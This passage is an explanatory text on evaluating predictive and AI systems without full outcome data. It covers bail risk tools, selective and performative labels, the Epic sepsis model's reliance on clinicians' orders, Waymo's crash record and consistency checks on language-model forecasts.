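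Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, a group that includes the statistician Kosuke Imai, analysed 1,891 first arrests from this trial. They counted two kinds of mistake: releasing someone on a signature who then commits a new crime, and requiring cash bail from someone who would not have committed one if released on a signature. The second kind is invisible, but the trial can still show whether the PSA made it more or less common. In each group,

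$$\text{unnecessary bail} + \text{correct releases} = \text{people who would not reoffend if released on a signature}.$$

Random assignment makes the right-hand side equal in the two groups on average, so any increase in correct releases, which can be observed, must mean an equal fall in unnecessary bail.

Suppose each group has 1,000 hearings. Without the PSA, judges release 700 people on a signature, of whom 140 reoffend and 560 do not. With it, they release 720, of whom 150 reoffend and 570 do not. The PSA leads to 10 more mistaken releases and 10 fewer cases of unnecessary bail, so the total number of mistakes is unchanged. We can work this out without knowing either group's total.

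In the real trial, seeing the PSA increased judges' agreement with its recommendations by 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly change their rate of mistakes.

The trial had no group in which the PSA decided alone, but the researchers knew what it recommended in every case. They could see what the defendant did when the PSA recommended bail and the judge chose a signature, but not when it recommended a signature and the judge required bail. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the same problem with small loans. Repayment records could show whether a stricter system was right to reject a borrower, but not whether a more generous one was right to accept an applicant the loan officers had turned down.

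Each hidden case is a mistake by either the PSA or the judge. If such cases make up 5% of the total, the difference between the two error rates could fall anywhere in a range 10 percentage points wide. The range was narrow enough to be useful in Dane County because the PSA's recommendation was usually harsher than the judge's decision when they disagreed. Following the PSA alone would have led to unnecessary bail significantly more often than the judge's decisions did.

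Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the PSA alone is less accurate than the judge, but across all defendants, this depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The judge was clearly better only if one case of unnecessary bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as one mistaken release. If the two count equally, the data do not show which was better. Llama 3, an open language model given the same information as the PSA, also required more unnecessary bail than the judge. A newer model given the whole case file might do better.

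These were interim data. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. New criminal activity occurred in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They estimate that requiring bail would change the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. If so, even a perfect prediction of who would reoffend would have given the judge little chance to prevent crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues' measure counts requiring bail from a future reoffender as a correct decision, even if the defendant pays and reoffends anyway.

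### When the record differs from the outcome

Even a visible result may not be the fact that decision-makers care about. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, distinguish five reasons why the labels in a dataset can mislead. Bail provides an example of each:

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Measurement error | The data record arrests, but many crimes never lead to one. |
| Intervention effects | Supervision stops a released defendant from reoffending. |
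| Selective labels | The data cannot show how a detained defendant would have behaved. |
| Selection bias | Judges detained most people from one group, so the data contain few outcomes for it. |
| Confounding | A threat in the courtroom, missing from the data, makes detention more likely and also signals danger. |

If the decision cannot affect the outcome, as when a system estimates the nutrients in a meal, the only remaining problem is measurement error. The problems can also occur together, and solving one may not solve the others. For example, releasing every defendant would provide all the missing labels, but those labels would still be records of arrests rather than crimes.

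Accuracy on new records shows only that a system can predict records. Guerdan and colleagues recommend a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, in which one imagines a system that predicts the recorded label perfectly and asks what worries remain. A perfect predictor of arrests would still give higher scores to people in heavily policed neighbourhoods, even if they committed no more crimes than anyone else.

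Some datasets replace the missing outcome with a misleading one. Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, studied 90,732 Pennsylvania cases labeled by whether the defendant came to court. Guards bring detained people to court, so almost all of them count as having appeared. If a system predicts that one of them would have stayed away if released, the prediction is counted as wrong under the usual scoring.

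They trained models using five treatments of these cases: keeping the labels, changing them all to "failed to appear", dropping the cases, dropping them but giving more weight to released defendants who resembled detained ones, and copying labels from the most similar released defendants. The treatment affected the predictions more than the choice among three types of model did. Reweighting made almost no difference compared with dropping the cases. This offers little reassurance, because reweighting can correct only for facts in the data, and judges usually have much fuller reports.

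### Predictions that change their own outcomes

A warning can be right and still look wrong because people acted on it. Suppose a hospital's system gives each of 100 patients a 60% chance of developing a dangerous infection if untreated, and 60 of them would in fact develop one. Doctors treat all 100, and only 10 become infected. The other 90 warnings look like false alarms in the record, but 50 of those patients would have been infected without treatment.

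The Brier score is misleading too. Had nobody received treatment, the system would have scored 0.24. Scored against the recorded results, it gets

$$\frac{10(0.6-1)^2 + 90(0.6-0)^2}{100} = 0.34.$$

A system that gave every patient a probability of 0.1 would score 0.09 on the same records, so retraining on them would teach the system to predict 0.1. If doctors then stopped treating these patients, 60 would become infected and the retrained system would score 0.49.

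Researchers call predictions performative when using them changes the outcomes they are about. Formally, let $\theta$ stand for a model's settings and $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results once people use the model. Its performative risk is its average error on that distribution:

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(X), Y)\big],$$

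where $f_\theta(X)$ is the prediction for case $X$, $Y$ the outcome and $\ell$ a measure of error, such as the squared difference. Ordinary testing assumes that $D$ stays the same whichever model people use. In the hospital, $D$ changed as soon as doctors stopped treating patients. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies the case in which a lender's model both changes the applicants' behaviour and determines whose repayment the lender sees.

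A model can have low performative risk without being useful. The system that predicts 0.1 would have a low error as long as doctors kept treating everyone for other reasons, but it would not help them decide whom to treat. For that, they need the risk without treatment, which the records of treated patients do not show.

A prediction can also make itself come true. If doctors withdraw life support because a system predicts that a comatose patient will not recover, the patient dies and the prediction looks correct. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) scores the model in such cases against experts' guesses about whether the patient would have recovered. This avoids counting the death as a success for the model, but the test can be no more accurate than those guesses.

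### Judging advice that nobody took

When people reject an AI system's advice, they see only the result of what they did instead. Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, asks whether an observer who sees the advice, the decision and its result in each of many rounds can still tell whether the decision-maker or the adviser was better informed.

If the adviser and the decision-maker simply choose what they each think best, the answer can be no. In Babichenko's example, a safe option always pays 2 and a risky one pays either 1 or 3. In a third of rounds, both prefer the safe option. In another third, both prefer the risky one, and it pays 3 four times out of five. In the remaining third, the adviser recommends the risky option but the decision-maker chooses the safe one.

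Two situations produce this record. In one, the adviser knows more, and the rejected option would have paid 3 with probability 0.8 and 1 otherwise, or 2.6 on average. Rejecting the advice then lost 0.6 on average each time. In the other, the decision-maker knows more, and the rejected option would have paid 3 with probability 0.4, or 1.8 on average, so rejecting the advice gained 0.2. The adviser's good record on accepted advice does not help to tell the two situations apart.

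Babichenko proves that the observer can identify the better-informed side if both sides choose at the same time and care only about winning the comparison. With two options, the decision-maker gains points equal to the payoff when the choices match and loses that many when they differ. This scoring gives the decision-maker a reason to choose badly. If everyone knows that one option pays 9 and the other pays 1, a decision-maker playing to win takes the better option only a tenth of the time and earns 1.8 on average instead of 9. With two options, no test that adds up points this way can both identify the better-informed side and guarantee more than half of the best achievable payoff. If one side sees the other's choice first, as usually happens with advice, no such test works in general.

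Asking for forecasts avoids most of this trouble. Both sides predict the result of the option the decision-maker chooses, and the observer compares their squared errors. An AI system that advises an accountant to become a nurse could also forecast the accountant's income in each career. Whichever career the accountant chooses, the observer can check one of the forecasts against the accountant's actual income.

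The forecast for the other career remains untested, and the system may be much better at predicting one career than the other. Babichenko's proofs also assume that one side knows everything the other knows and more. This assumption will often fail for a person and an AI system, because each knows something the other does not.

### When only deliberate randomness will do

Comparing judges cannot show how people whom every judge detains would behave if released. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) gives the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. If unrecorded facts also influence judges' decisions, released people with similar records are a poor guide. A reliable estimate would then require releasing some of these defendants at random.

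Acting on a few randomly chosen cases that would normally be rejected can greatly reduce uncertainty about the hidden outcomes. Suppose a bank has the same figures as the court: it approves 700 of 1,000 loan applicants, and 140 default. It then lends to 30 of the 300 rejected applicants, chosen at random, and 12 of them default. This suggests that about 40% of the rejected applicants would default, and 26% of all applicants. The 95% interval for all applicants is roughly 21–31%, compared with a possible range of 14–44% before. *Hidden Tails* (2026) develops a way to rank hidden outcomes by how much revealing each would reduce the uncertainty relative to its cost, so a bank need not sample every kind of applicant equally.

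Such experiments are easiest to justify when decision-makers don't know which option is better and a mistake would do little lasting harm. A bank can keep the test loans small and treat the defaults as a cost of research, although borrowers who cannot repay also suffer. Dane County avoided much of the ethical difficulty by randomising what the judge saw while still letting the judge decide. That design reveals new outcomes only when the information leads the judge to release someone who would otherwise have had to post bail.

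It would be wrong to release murder suspects by lottery to test a system's predictions of violence, or to withhold a treatment known to work in order to check a warning. In such cases, researchers should report the full range of possible results, even if it is too wide to show whether the system works.

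## Records from AI systems in use

When an organisation starts using an AI system, it begins to collect evidence from real cases and users, but the outcomes may still be months away. In the meantime, the organisation can monitor the system's inputs and outputs, how often users override it, what they complain about, and whichever outcomes arrive first.

Suppose a hospital uses a system to predict which patients will have to return within a year of going home. Staff can compare the patients' ages and diagnoses with those in the data the developers used. They can also check whether the system has started flagging far more patients, how often doctors reject its predictions, and how many patients return in the first few weeks.

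None of these signs measures accuracy directly. The system may flag more patients because of a software fault or a bad flu season. Doctors who override it less often may have learned that it is reliable, or they may have stopped checking. Complaints come only from people who notice a mistake and report it, so if complaints double in a month, the hospital cannot conclude that errors have doubled. For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and gathered views at three workshops with federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. One participant warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.

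### When good results arrive first

Early outcomes can mislead too. Suppose a bank makes 1,000 one-year loans on a system's advice, and 800 borrowers will repay while 200 will default. After three months, 400 have repaid early and only 10 have missed enough payments to count as defaulters. Among the 410 loans whose outcomes the bank knows, the default rate is 2.4%, about an eighth of the true 20%.

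Let $q$ be the true share of bad results, and let $b$ and $g$ be the shares of the bad and good results that have already appeared. The rate of bad results among the known outcomes is

$$\frac{qb}{qb+(1-q)g}.$$

This equals $q$ only if bad and good results appear equally fast. Here $b$ is 0.05 and $g$ is 0.5, and making more loans would not change either.

The delay can also make a new version of a system look better than the old one. If the bank updates the system in March and compares the two versions in June, few of the new version's bad loans will have had time to default.

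A fairer comparison uses loans of the same age and counts all of them, including those still running. If 10 of the bank's 1,000 new loans defaulted within three months, and in earlier years 1% of loans also defaulted within three months and 20% did so eventually, the bank can expect about 20% of the new loans to default. This treats early defaults as a surrogate outcome, so it fails if the timing of defaults has changed, for example because the bank now gives borrowers longer to catch up on missed payments.

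### Changes in the cases and changes in what they mean

A system's past accuracy may stop being a good guide because of drift, which can take two forms. Write $x$ for the recorded facts about a case and $y$ for its outcome. How often each combination occurs depends on two things:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x).$$

If a hospital opens a cancer ward, $P(x)$ changes because the system assesses more cancer patients, but a patient with given symptoms and test results is in as much danger as before. Statisticians call this covariate shift. If a drug-resistant infection spreads, $P(y \mid x)$ changes, and patients with the same symptoms and test results are now in more danger. This is called concept drift.

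Staff who monitor inputs can notice covariate shift. This shift does not always make a system less accurate, since the new cases may be easier. Staff can miss concept drift completely because the patients look the same in the records.

### Estimating accuracy from a system's confidence

One method estimates accuracy without any new outcomes. If a system is well calibrated, it is right about 90% of the time when it gives its answer a probability of 0.9. Let $c_i$ be the probability that the system gives to its own answer in case $i$. The estimated accuracy over $n$ cases is the average confidence:

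$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i.$$

Suppose a system gives an answer with confidence 0.9 in 800 of 1,000 cases and 0.6 in the other 200. Its estimated accuracy is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 84\%$. The table shows what happens if the hospital starts to see harder cases, or if the cases stay the same but a new infection makes the confident answers right only 70% of the time.

| | Originally | Harder cases | New infection |
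|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with confidence 0.9 | 800 | 400 | 800 |
| Cases with confidence 0.6 | 200 | 600 | 200 |
| Estimated accuracy | 84% | 72% | 84% |
| Actual accuracy | 84% | 72% | 68% |

The method works for the harder cases because the system's confidence falls along with its accuracy. It fails for the new infection because the system has no information showing that its answers have become less reliable.

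The method can fail even under covariate shift if the system is calibrated only on average. Suppose two thirds of the patients in the 0.9 group are young, and the system is right about 95% of the young patients and 80% of the older ones. Its average accuracy is 90%, which matches its confidence. If the hospital later treats only older patients, the method will still estimate 90% accuracy for this group, but the actual accuracy will be 80%.

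To detect concept drift, the hospital needs some outcomes. It may not need many if it can choose the cases at random and have specialists establish what was wrong with each patient. If the actual accuracy were 68%, a sample of 100 cases would have a 95% margin of error of about 9 percentage points, which is small enough to rule out the estimated 84%. Cases that users complain about would not be suitable, because they are not a random sample.

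### The Epic sepsis model

In sepsis, a severe reaction to an infection damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. More than half of US hospitals use record-keeping software from Epic Systems. In 2018 Epic released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, while random guessing gives 0.5.

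Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on about 38,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It missed 67% of all patients with sepsis.

Much of the difference came from how each side defined sepsis. Epic used billing codes to identify sepsis and dated its onset to when clinicians intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic had in effect trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and excluded scores produced after clinicians had intervened. Singh considered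 Epic's definition less useful to hospitals and patients, though he did not think its analysis was wrong.

Results elsewhere were similar. In a review of 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools by researchers at Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, the sepsis model had an average AUC of 0.65, according to TechTarget. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, describes a study in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. A hospital therefore could not rely on another hospital's results for the same software.

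### Predicting sepsis or reading the doctors' suspicions

When doctors suspect sepsis, they order tests and treatments, which are entered in the patient's record. A model that uses the record can raise its score because a doctor is already worried. Suppose a doctor notices at 8:30 that a patient is confused and orders a blood test for lactate, a common sign of sepsis. The order raises the model's score at 8:45. At 10:00 the doctor orders antibiotics and a blood culture, and researchers later use those orders to date the start of sepsis. By that measure the model gave 75 minutes' warning, but its score rose 15 minutes after the doctor ordered the lactate test.

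Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, point out that ordinary checks for leakage would not catch this. The lactate order was already in the record at 8:45, so the model used no information from the future. But such a model may fail before anyone suspects anything, which is when it would be most useful. The paper cites a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models using only administrative data and staff activity, with no test results or vital signs, came close to the accuracy of models that used the full record.

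In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested whether Epic's model depended on such clues. They used records from 77,000 adult patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors'* (2024). The model's AUC was 0.62 when they included all predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.53 when they used only predictions made before a blood culture order, and to 0.47, no better than guessing, when they used only those made before any sign that clinicians were planning treatment.

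The drop does not measure exactly how much the model's performance depended on the doctors because, as Yang and colleagues note, cutting off the later predictions also changes which patients remain in the test and how common sepsis is among them. Epic, quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, responded that several organisations using different workflows had published evidence that the model improved patients' outcomes. Both findings could be right, since an alert may speed up treatment even when a doctor already suspects sepsis. But a hospital that wants a warning before doctors notice anything would have little reason to trust this model.

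Yang and colleagues recommend that researchers choose in advance a recorded sign that a doctor suspected a problem, such as the first relevant test order, and score only the predictions made before it. They should then repeat the analysis with other signs, because a doctor may have been worried for an hour before writing anything down. To support the stronger claim that a model detected a change before the doctors did, independent reviewers would have to judge what was recognisable at the time. They would see only the records available by a given hour, such as six in the morning, for some patients who later developed complications and some who did not.

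### What has changed since

Epic released a redesigned model in 2022 that hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model. When they counted only predictions made before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the new model's AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. The new model therefore depends much less on clinicians' suspicions, at least those reflected in their orders.

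It still raises many false alarms. When each health system set the alert threshold low enough to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold ranged from 14 to 37 on a scale of 100, although all four systems had adjusted the model to their own patients. At Michigan, the researchers also had to leave out 30% of sepsis cases because the patients met the criteria within their first hour, before the blood count that the model needs for a reliable score was available.

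The alerts may also have affected the labels. Wong and colleagues counted patients as having sepsis only if they showed signs of organ damage and clinicians had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to place those orders, the patient is more likely to count as a sepsis case and the alert as correct. Cases that doctors miss and never treat are not counted. A large distortion is less likely because recorded sepsis rates did not change when the new model arrived, and all four health systems had already been using alerts from the old one.

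A hospital can avoid influencing its doctors by running the model without showing them its scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) examined 31,951 hospital stays at Tufts Medicine, where the new model was running this way. The model's AUC was 0.86, so the good results elsewhere probably did not come mainly from alerts changing the doctors' behaviour.

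But that figure comes from a generous scoring method, which takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. Doctors do not know when sepsis will begin, so they cannot pick out those eight hours. When Tuttle and colleagues instead tested every hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the average AUC was only 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one instead of 6.

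Tufts had not adjusted the model to its own patients, which may partly explain this low result. Wong and colleagues found an AUC between 0.75 and 0.85 for single predictions over the next 12 hours. Neither study measured whether the model saves lives. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new model, and more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old one.

### What a record without failures can show

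Some failures are so rare that an organisation may never have seen one. Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a perfect record, we set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

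If a chatbot has answered 3,000 questions without giving dangerous advice, the 95% upper bound on its rate of dangerous answers is about 1 in 1,000. At a million questions a day, that rate would mean about 1,000 dangerous answers daily. The bound assumes that the trials resemble future use, so safe answers to 3,000 easy questions would be weak evidence about the chatbot's answers to hard ones.

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. They estimated that the cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate was no higher than human drivers'. This corresponds to a human rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, since

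$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million}.$$

A good system could easily fail this test. If self-driving cars caused half as many deaths per mile as human drivers do, they would have only a 22% chance of driving that far without a death. After one death, the distance needed for the same conclusion rises to about 435 million miles.

### Waymo's driverless miles

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This is close to Kalra and Paddock's figure, but Waymo says it has not yet driven enough to draw conclusions about deaths, and it does not report them separately. Their estimate also uses a nationwide fatality rate, while Waymo's comparison covers only city streets, excluding freeways.

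Less severe crashes are common enough to compare. Waymo's cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about 182 crashes, 82% fewer than the 1,023 expected of human drivers over the same distance. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the reduction was 95%, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. Even with only 3 such crashes, chance alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large. If the human rate is right, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%.

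The human crash rate is an estimate because police never hear about many minor crashes. Waymo raised it on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off, a comparison that needed no such adjustment. The company did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require and published the data so that others could check it. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the American insurers' research institute IIHS, describes an independent study that also found a lower crash rate over about 50 million driverless miles.

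The record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes than the average human driver on the same cities' streets. It is weaker evidence about other places, since the reduction was 90% in San Francisco but 65% in Los Angeles, and none of the cities gets much snow. The human average also includes drivers who are drunk or looking at their phones, so a comparison with sober, attentive drivers would probably show a smaller advantage.

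Software updates make it harder to apply the record to the cars now on the road. Waymo pools the miles from all its past software and hardware, so a much less safe release could barely change the overall figure. Suppose the newest release had driven 10 million of the 271.3 million miles and was no safer than a human driver. It would have had about 38 injury crashes instead of 7, but the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 79%.

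Waymo replies that splitting the miles into smaller groups makes the statistics weaker, and that it assesses each release separately before using it. The $3/n$ rule shows how much this matters for different kinds of crash. To show that a new release is better than human drivers, its cars would have to drive roughly this far without a single crash of that kind:

| Kind of crash | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed |
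|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death (nationwide rate) | 0.0109 | 275 million |

Waymo's fleet drives millions of miles a week, so the company can learn about injury crashes soon after a software update. It would probably replace the software long before the fleet had driven enough miles to measure the rate of deaths. The only way to use the driving record for deaths is then to pool miles from successive releases, which requires assuming that the new release is at least as safe as the old ones.

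### Why most AI systems lack such a record

Waymo's comparison requires counts of crashes and miles, and a reliable crash rate for human drivers. Users of most AI systems don't have such complete data. Rao and colleagues found that companies have few incentives to report incidents, and that those who want to report them often don't know where to do so. Existing incident databases each use their own criteria, and workshop participants thought that news coverage heavily influences which incidents are included. A database that collects only failures also cannot provide a failure rate, because it does not record how often people used the system without trouble.

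The people who could assemble the missing information often work for different organisations. A developer may not know how its customers use a model, and a customer may not know when the developer has changed it. Privacy law can prevent the two from sharing logs. These findings come from workshop comments and published papers, so they show which problems practitioners face but not how common those problems are.

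*Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) proposes filling part of the gap with large panels of people who use commercial AI systems for realistic tasks and describe how they rely on the systems, adapt them or give up. The paper compares this to monitoring medicines after approval. Such panels could reveal problems that never become incidents, such as staff spending more time correcting a system's work than it saves them.

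Harm spread thinly over many people is especially hard to find in any record. Suppose a chatbot's financial advice costs each of a million users 1% of their savings. Each loss would look like ordinary bad luck, so nobody would have an incident to report. Only a comparison with similar people who had not followed the advice could reveal the harm.

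## Consistency among an AI's own answers

A tester can look for mistakes without knowing the outcomes by asking a system several related questions and checking whether the answers are consistent. Suppose a system gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning a football World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. A team must get through the group stage to win, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong, even if nobody can tell which.

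In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed using such contradictions to test systems whose answers people cannot grade. One was Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than any human. Rotating or mirroring a position without pawns or castling doesn't change who is winning, but it sometimes changed Leela's evaluation drastically. Among 200,000 positions, only 0.6% had evaluations that differed by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win).

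Researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 criminal suspects and asked whether to grant bail. In 78 cases, the model denied bail to a suspect but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's record worse. At least one of the two decisions in each case must be a mistake, even though nobody knows what the suspects would have done if released.

### Four consistency checks

$f(A)$ is the probability that a system gives to an event $A$, and $f(A \mid B)$ is the probability it gives to $A$ if $B$ happens. In the examples below, $A$ is the event that a fusion power station supplies a national grid in 2040.

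| Check | Rule | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | $f(A) + f(\text{not } A) = 1$ | 0.7 that fusion supplies a grid and 0.4 that it does not |
| Consequence | $f(A) \le f(B)$ if $A$ implies $B$ | 0.7 that fusion supplies a grid in 2040 and 0.6 that anyone has built a fusion power station by then |
| Conditional probability | $f(B)\,f(A \mid B) = f(A \text{ and } B)$ | 0.5 that a prototype works by 2035, 0.8 that fusion then supplies a grid, and 0.6 that both happen |
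| Expected evidence | $f(A) = f(A \mid B)f(B) + f(A \mid \text{not } B)(1-f(B))$ | 0.7 that fusion supplies a grid, but 0.8 if the prototype works, 0.2 if it does not, and 0.5 that it works |

The last rule requires today's forecast to equal the average of the forecasts the system would make after learning whether the prototype worked. In the example, that average is $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, so either the forecast of 0.7 is too high or one of the other answers is wrong.

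### Measuring a contradiction by a guaranteed loss

Testers need a common unit to compare violations of different consistency rules. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) uses the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the system's probabilities.

Suppose a system gives probability $a$ to an event and $b$ to its opposite. The bettor replaces these with $p$ and $1-p$, so that they add up to 1. For each question, the bettor earns the logarithm of the bettor's probability for the actual result, minus the logarithm of the system's probability for it.

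If the event happens, the bettor gave it $p$ on both questions. The system gave it $a$ on one question and, by implication, $1-b$ on the other. The bettor's total profit is

$$2\log p - \log\big(a(1-b)\big).$$

If the event does not happen, the profit is

$$2\log(1-p) - \log\big((1-a)b\big).$$

Raising $p$ increases the first profit and reduces the second, so the bettor guarantees the most by making them equal. This gives

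$$p = \frac{\sqrt{a(1-b)}}{\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)b}},$$

and a guaranteed profit of

$$-2\log\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)b}\right).$$

With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.6$, the two square roots are about 0.447 and 0.548, which add up to 0.995, so the profit is about 0.01. The bettor's forecasts are 0.45 and 0.55, and their combined logarithmic score beats the system's by 0.01 whether or not the event happens. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the guaranteed profit is at least 0.01.

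The measure treats errors near 0 and 1 as more serious. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but they guarantee the bettor about 0.057. The system has in effect given the same event both an 89% and a 99% chance of happening, so the chances that it will not happen, 11% and 1%, differ by a factor of 11.

### Did consistent models forecast better?

Paleka and colleagues tested eight language models as forecasters, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview, most of them both with and without written reasoning. They used 242 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that software had written from news articles. All the questions had resolved by September 2024, after the models' training cutoffs. A language model combined them into groups of related questions for ten consistency checks, and most forecasters answered 5,000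 groups.

The researchers then compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score. Lower Brier scores are better, so a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. They measured inconsistency with the betting measure and with a second measure that compares each contradiction with what random noise could produce.

| Check | Platform questions | News questions |
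|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 and 0.87 | 0.71 and 0.69 |
| Negation | 0.60 and 0.67 | −0.36 and −0.13 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 and 0.77 | −0.11 and 0.06 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 and 0.85 | 0.49 and 0.66 |

Each cell lists the betting measure first. The correlation of 0.92 is the highest of the 40 correlations for individual checks, so it probably overstates how well that check would do on new models. Each correlation is based on at most 14 forecasters, several of them versions of the same model. With so few, a correlation of −0.36 could easily be chance.

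More capable models may simply be better at both forecasting and logic. To see how much general ability might explain, the researchers also correlated the models' Brier scores with their errors on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. These correlations were 0.55 for the platform questions and 0.38 for the news questions, slightly lower than the betting measure's 0.62 and 0.49. Consistency may therefore add little to what a tester could learn from a general-knowledge test.

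### Tests on newer models

These 2024 models were often very inconsistent. OpenAI's o1-mini failed more than half of the negation checks. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven newer models in October 2026 and found that their probabilities for a complete set of possibilities typically added up to within 0.02 of 1. Its questions were self-contained puzzles, so the two results are not directly comparable.

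Potash's main test was harder. In one puzzle, newspapers of unknown reliability report on whether a textile plant will close. A model estimates the chance of closure, the chance that a certain newspaper is careful, and the chance of closure both if that newspaper is careful and if it is careless. Under the expected-evidence rule, the first estimate should equal a value calculated from the others. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the two differed by less than 2 percentage points on average. For the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, the typical gap was equivalent to about 9 points for probabilities near 50%.

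Potash constructed the puzzles, so he could calculate the correct probabilities. Every model tended to make larger errors where its answers were more inconsistent, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Differences in ability between models cannot explain these correlations, since each was measured within a single model, but differences in difficulty between puzzles might. Part of the correlation is also arithmetic, because two answers that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth.

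A large contradiction is thus a good reason to distrust an answer, but it doesn't show how to correct the answer. When the contradiction was large, the calculated value was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash but only 28% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on the next day's share prices. They divided the possible price changes into four ranges and asked for the probability of each of the 14 combinations of these ranges that were neither impossible nor certain. They scored inconsistency as the highest guaranteed profit per unit staked from bets at the model's stated probabilities. This score also equals the smallest limit within which every probability can be adjusted to make all the answers consistent. With a score of 0.002, for instance, no probability needs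 to change by more than 0.002.

The consistency scores ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The models' rankings on the two scores had a correlation of 0.91, although some models might have memorised the outcomes. Consistency was also much easier to measure precisely. It distinguished 101 of the 105 pairs of models with statistical confidence, whereas the Brier score distinguished 32.

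The way testers ask questions also affects how consistent the answers are. GPT-OSS-120B became almost perfectly consistent when it answered all 14 questions at once, presumably because it could adjust its numbers to fit together. Users ask questions one at a time, so testers should do the same. In separate conversations, the model became less consistent when the user mentioned that their phone battery was at 70%. Averaging five attempts barely improved consistency, because 95% of the model's answers were the same every time.

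### Why consistent answers can still be wrong

A system that answers 50% to everything passes the negation, consequence and expected-evidence checks. It fails the conditional check, because $0.5 \times 0.5$ is 0.25 rather than 0.5. This may be one reason conditional checks tracked accuracy better than most others.

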